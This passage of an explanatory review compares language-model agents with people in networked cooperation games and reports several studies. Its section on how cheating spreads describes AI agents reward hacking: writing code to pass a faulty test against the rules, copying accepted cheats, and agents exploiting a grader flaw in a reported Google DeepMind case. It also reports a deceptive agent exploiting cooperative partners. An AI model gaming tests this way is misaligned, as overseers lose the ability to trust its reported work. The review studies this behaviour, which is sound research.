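| Uneven network, fixed ties | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, ties reshuffled every round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, ties reshuffled every round | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

On the fixed grid, the agents were almost interchangeable. If each had cooperated with a 29.1% chance in each of 51 rounds, their cooperation rates would have had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points by luck alone. The students' rates varied far more than that, because some students cooperated often and others hardly ever.

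Both students and agents took account of how many neighbours had cooperated, but the agents' chance of cooperating often changed more sharply and less regularly with that number. On the grid, the agents' chance of cooperating differed from the students' by 39 percentage points after cooperating and 22 points after defecting, averaged across different levels of cooperation among neighbours.

### Why a matching average is not enough

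Because some of the students may have chosen at random, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced some of the agents with random choosers. On the grid, the average gap between the students' and the agents' cooperation over time was 8.3 points with no random choosers and smallest, at 3.7 points, when 60% of the agents chose at random. Random choosers cooperate half the time, so adding them raised the agents' average cooperation, which had been lower than the students'. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence that 60% of the students chose at random.

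Llama 4's average is also weaker evidence because the researchers chose the model from nine with very different levels of cooperation, and one of the nine could easily have come close to the students by luck.

Two populations can have the same average cooperation rate and still react very differently to a defector. Suppose players on a large grid have four neighbours each, and each cooperates with a probability of 20% plus half the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Average cooperation settles at 40%, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. If the probability is instead 4% plus nine tenths of that share, the average also settles at 40%.

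If one player starts to defect permanently, the other players together eventually make about 0.35 fewer cooperative choices per round under the first rule and about 2.4 fewer under the second. Agents that respond more steeply than people could therefore exaggerate how far a defection would spread, even if their average matched people's.

### Fixed ties and assigned personalities

An earlier study found that even the averages differed. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiment in which people cooperated more when they kept the same neighbours. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act like humans, in groups of 8 or 25. GPT-4 instead cooperated more when its neighbours kept changing. In the larger groups, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the benefit or the number of neighbours.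 Both models are now old, so these results may not apply to current models.

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave each agent one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The main simulations used 50 agents with fixed ties, all run on a very small model, LLaMA-3.2-3B. Most of these simulations lasted 20 rounds, and agents could choose a different move for each neighbour. In two-player games, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%.

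Both partners cooperated on 47.8% of ties in a network where every agent had four neighbours, 45.6% in one with a few random shortcuts, 36.7% in one with many, and 42.0% in a scale-free network. Qiu argues that clustering protected cooperators and that shortcuts let defectors reach them. But the four-neighbour network had a clustering coefficient of only 0.09, compared with 0.34 and 0.14 for the two with shortcuts, so clustering can't explain why it had the most cooperation. It ranked first in all three sets of runs with different random starting conditions, although its rate varied from 47.8% to 64.6%.

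The personalities of the hubs had a larger effect. Cooperation reached 67.5% when the best-connected tenth of the agents had a cooperative personality type, compared with 28.0% when they had a more self-interested type and 43.8% when personalities were random. Part of this effect is direct, since a hub that defects prevents mutual cooperation on its many ties even if it influences nobody. The hubs had these personalities from the start, so the simulations, unlike Zimmermann's test, don't show what happens when an established cooperative hub switches to defection.

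Removing the agents' record of past moves with each partner hardly changed how often they cooperated. The agents seem to have followed their assigned personalities more than they reciprocated, so they are a poor guide to how people react when a partner starts defecting. Cooperation also depended heavily on the language model. On the network without shortcuts, the cooperation rate was 14.3% with a Gemma model and 6.3% with a Qwen model.

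### Eight agents that can change partners

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) let agents change their ties. Groups of eight played for 16 rounds. Each agent started with $1 and could pay $0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour $0.10. After each round, agents could drop a randomly chosen neighbour or add a randomly chosen stranger, knowing the other agent's last move.

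Each group started on a small-world network (local clusters with some shortcuts), a network with hubs, or a random network. The table shows how often agents cooperated when all eight used the same model.

| Model | Small-world | With hubs | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

In groups that mixed the four models, overall cooperation was 66% on the small-world network, 70% on the network with hubs and 76% on the random one. Fardnia and colleagues credit the random structure for the higher figure. However, agents in these groups began with an average of 6.25, 3.5 and 2.5 ties respectively, so the number of ties could explain the difference just as well. Agents had to defect when they couldn't afford to cooperate, and an agent that cooperated with six defectors would run short of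 money after three rounds, whereas one that cooperated with two could continue for ten.

Cooperative groups gained ties and uncooperative ones tended to lose them, much as in the model of Cavaliere and colleagues. But every group could change its ties, so the study can't show whether this freedom increased cooperation. Cooperation was 65% with neutral instructions, 89% when the researchers told agents to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when they told them to maximise society's. The models were small, and the study first appeared at a workshop in 2025, so its results may not hold for newer models or larger groups.

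### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) studied much larger networks of more recent models, but the agents wrote software instead of playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

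Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. The other 191 decided for themselves after seeing their neighbours' code from the previous round. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

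The planted cheater can't have started all the cheating. Its six neighbours made up at most 3% of the 191 agents, but 11% cheated in the first round, so most of those who cheated had not seen its code. Some may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when they saw no earlier work.

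Vaid's smaller experiments, which changed only what agents saw, give clearer evidence of copying. In the model used for the networks, seeing one cheat that the system had accepted raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was high partly because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents also copied a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected, with 34% cheating after they saw it.

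Cheating in these networks differs from defection in two ways that affect how it spreads. A cheater takes nothing from its neighbours, so they have no payoff-based reason to cut ties with it, and they had no way to do so in these networks. Cheating also works just as well when everyone does it, whereas defectors in a prisoner's dilemma earn less as their partners copy them.

Bad conduct can therefore spread by example through a mostly well-behaved population even if nobody exploits anyone. An honest minority may do little to stop it by staying silent. In the month-long experiment by Mao and colleagues, a committed minority could sustain cooperation because others earned more by cooperating with its members. A quarter of the agents in Vaid's networks were committed to honesty, but other agents did not benefit in this way from their example. When the honest agents posted warnings about the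 faulty test, cheating reached 12%, compared with 30% without the warnings.

How far cheating spread also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

In a case at Google DeepMind, 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 problems in about an hour when one found a flaw in the automatic grader, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through a shared library and the agents had "solved" the other 34. This rapid spread doesn't necessarily mean that the first cheater corrupted honest agents. In other incidents, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents who picked up bad conduct from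 others may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

### Defectors among agents that already cooperate

No published study appears to have let language-model agents establish cooperation on a network with changeable ties and then added a defector. The closest test is in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), where four agents harvested a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. They had three simulated months to settle on sustainable harvests before a selfish newcomer joined. In one successful run, the newcomer took a lot at first, then cut back after discussions with the others. The group had no network, and its members could not exclude the newcomer.

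Han and colleagues surrounded a single agent with four scripted cooperators and, after five rounds, began replacing them with defectors. In their results section, they report that Claude and GPT-4 almost stopped cooperating once three neighbours defected, but in their discussion they name GPT-4 and Mistral as the models that adapted. Since the neighbours followed a script, the test could not show whether defection would spread through a group.

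In other studies, the defector is present from the start, and the outcome depends on the game and the models. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of shared-resource game. Groups of four cooperative GPT-5-mini agents always lasted the full 12 rounds, but groups with one uncooperative member lasted only six on average. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that four Claude agents could keep one habitual defector contributing to a common pool 99.5% of the time over 20 rounds, counting any contribution above zero. In mixed groups with two habitual defectors and no manager to punish them, both defectors drifted towards contributing nothing.

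It also matters for these agents whether cooperators can respond to a particular defector. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied a four-player game in which everyone shared the benefits of cooperation. When agents could exchange messages, one deceptive agent earned 7.13 points per round while its three cooperative partners earned 1.38 each. The researchers calculated that in a two-player game, where a cooperator could stop helping a partner who defected, evolution would eliminate deceptive agents if messages were allowed.
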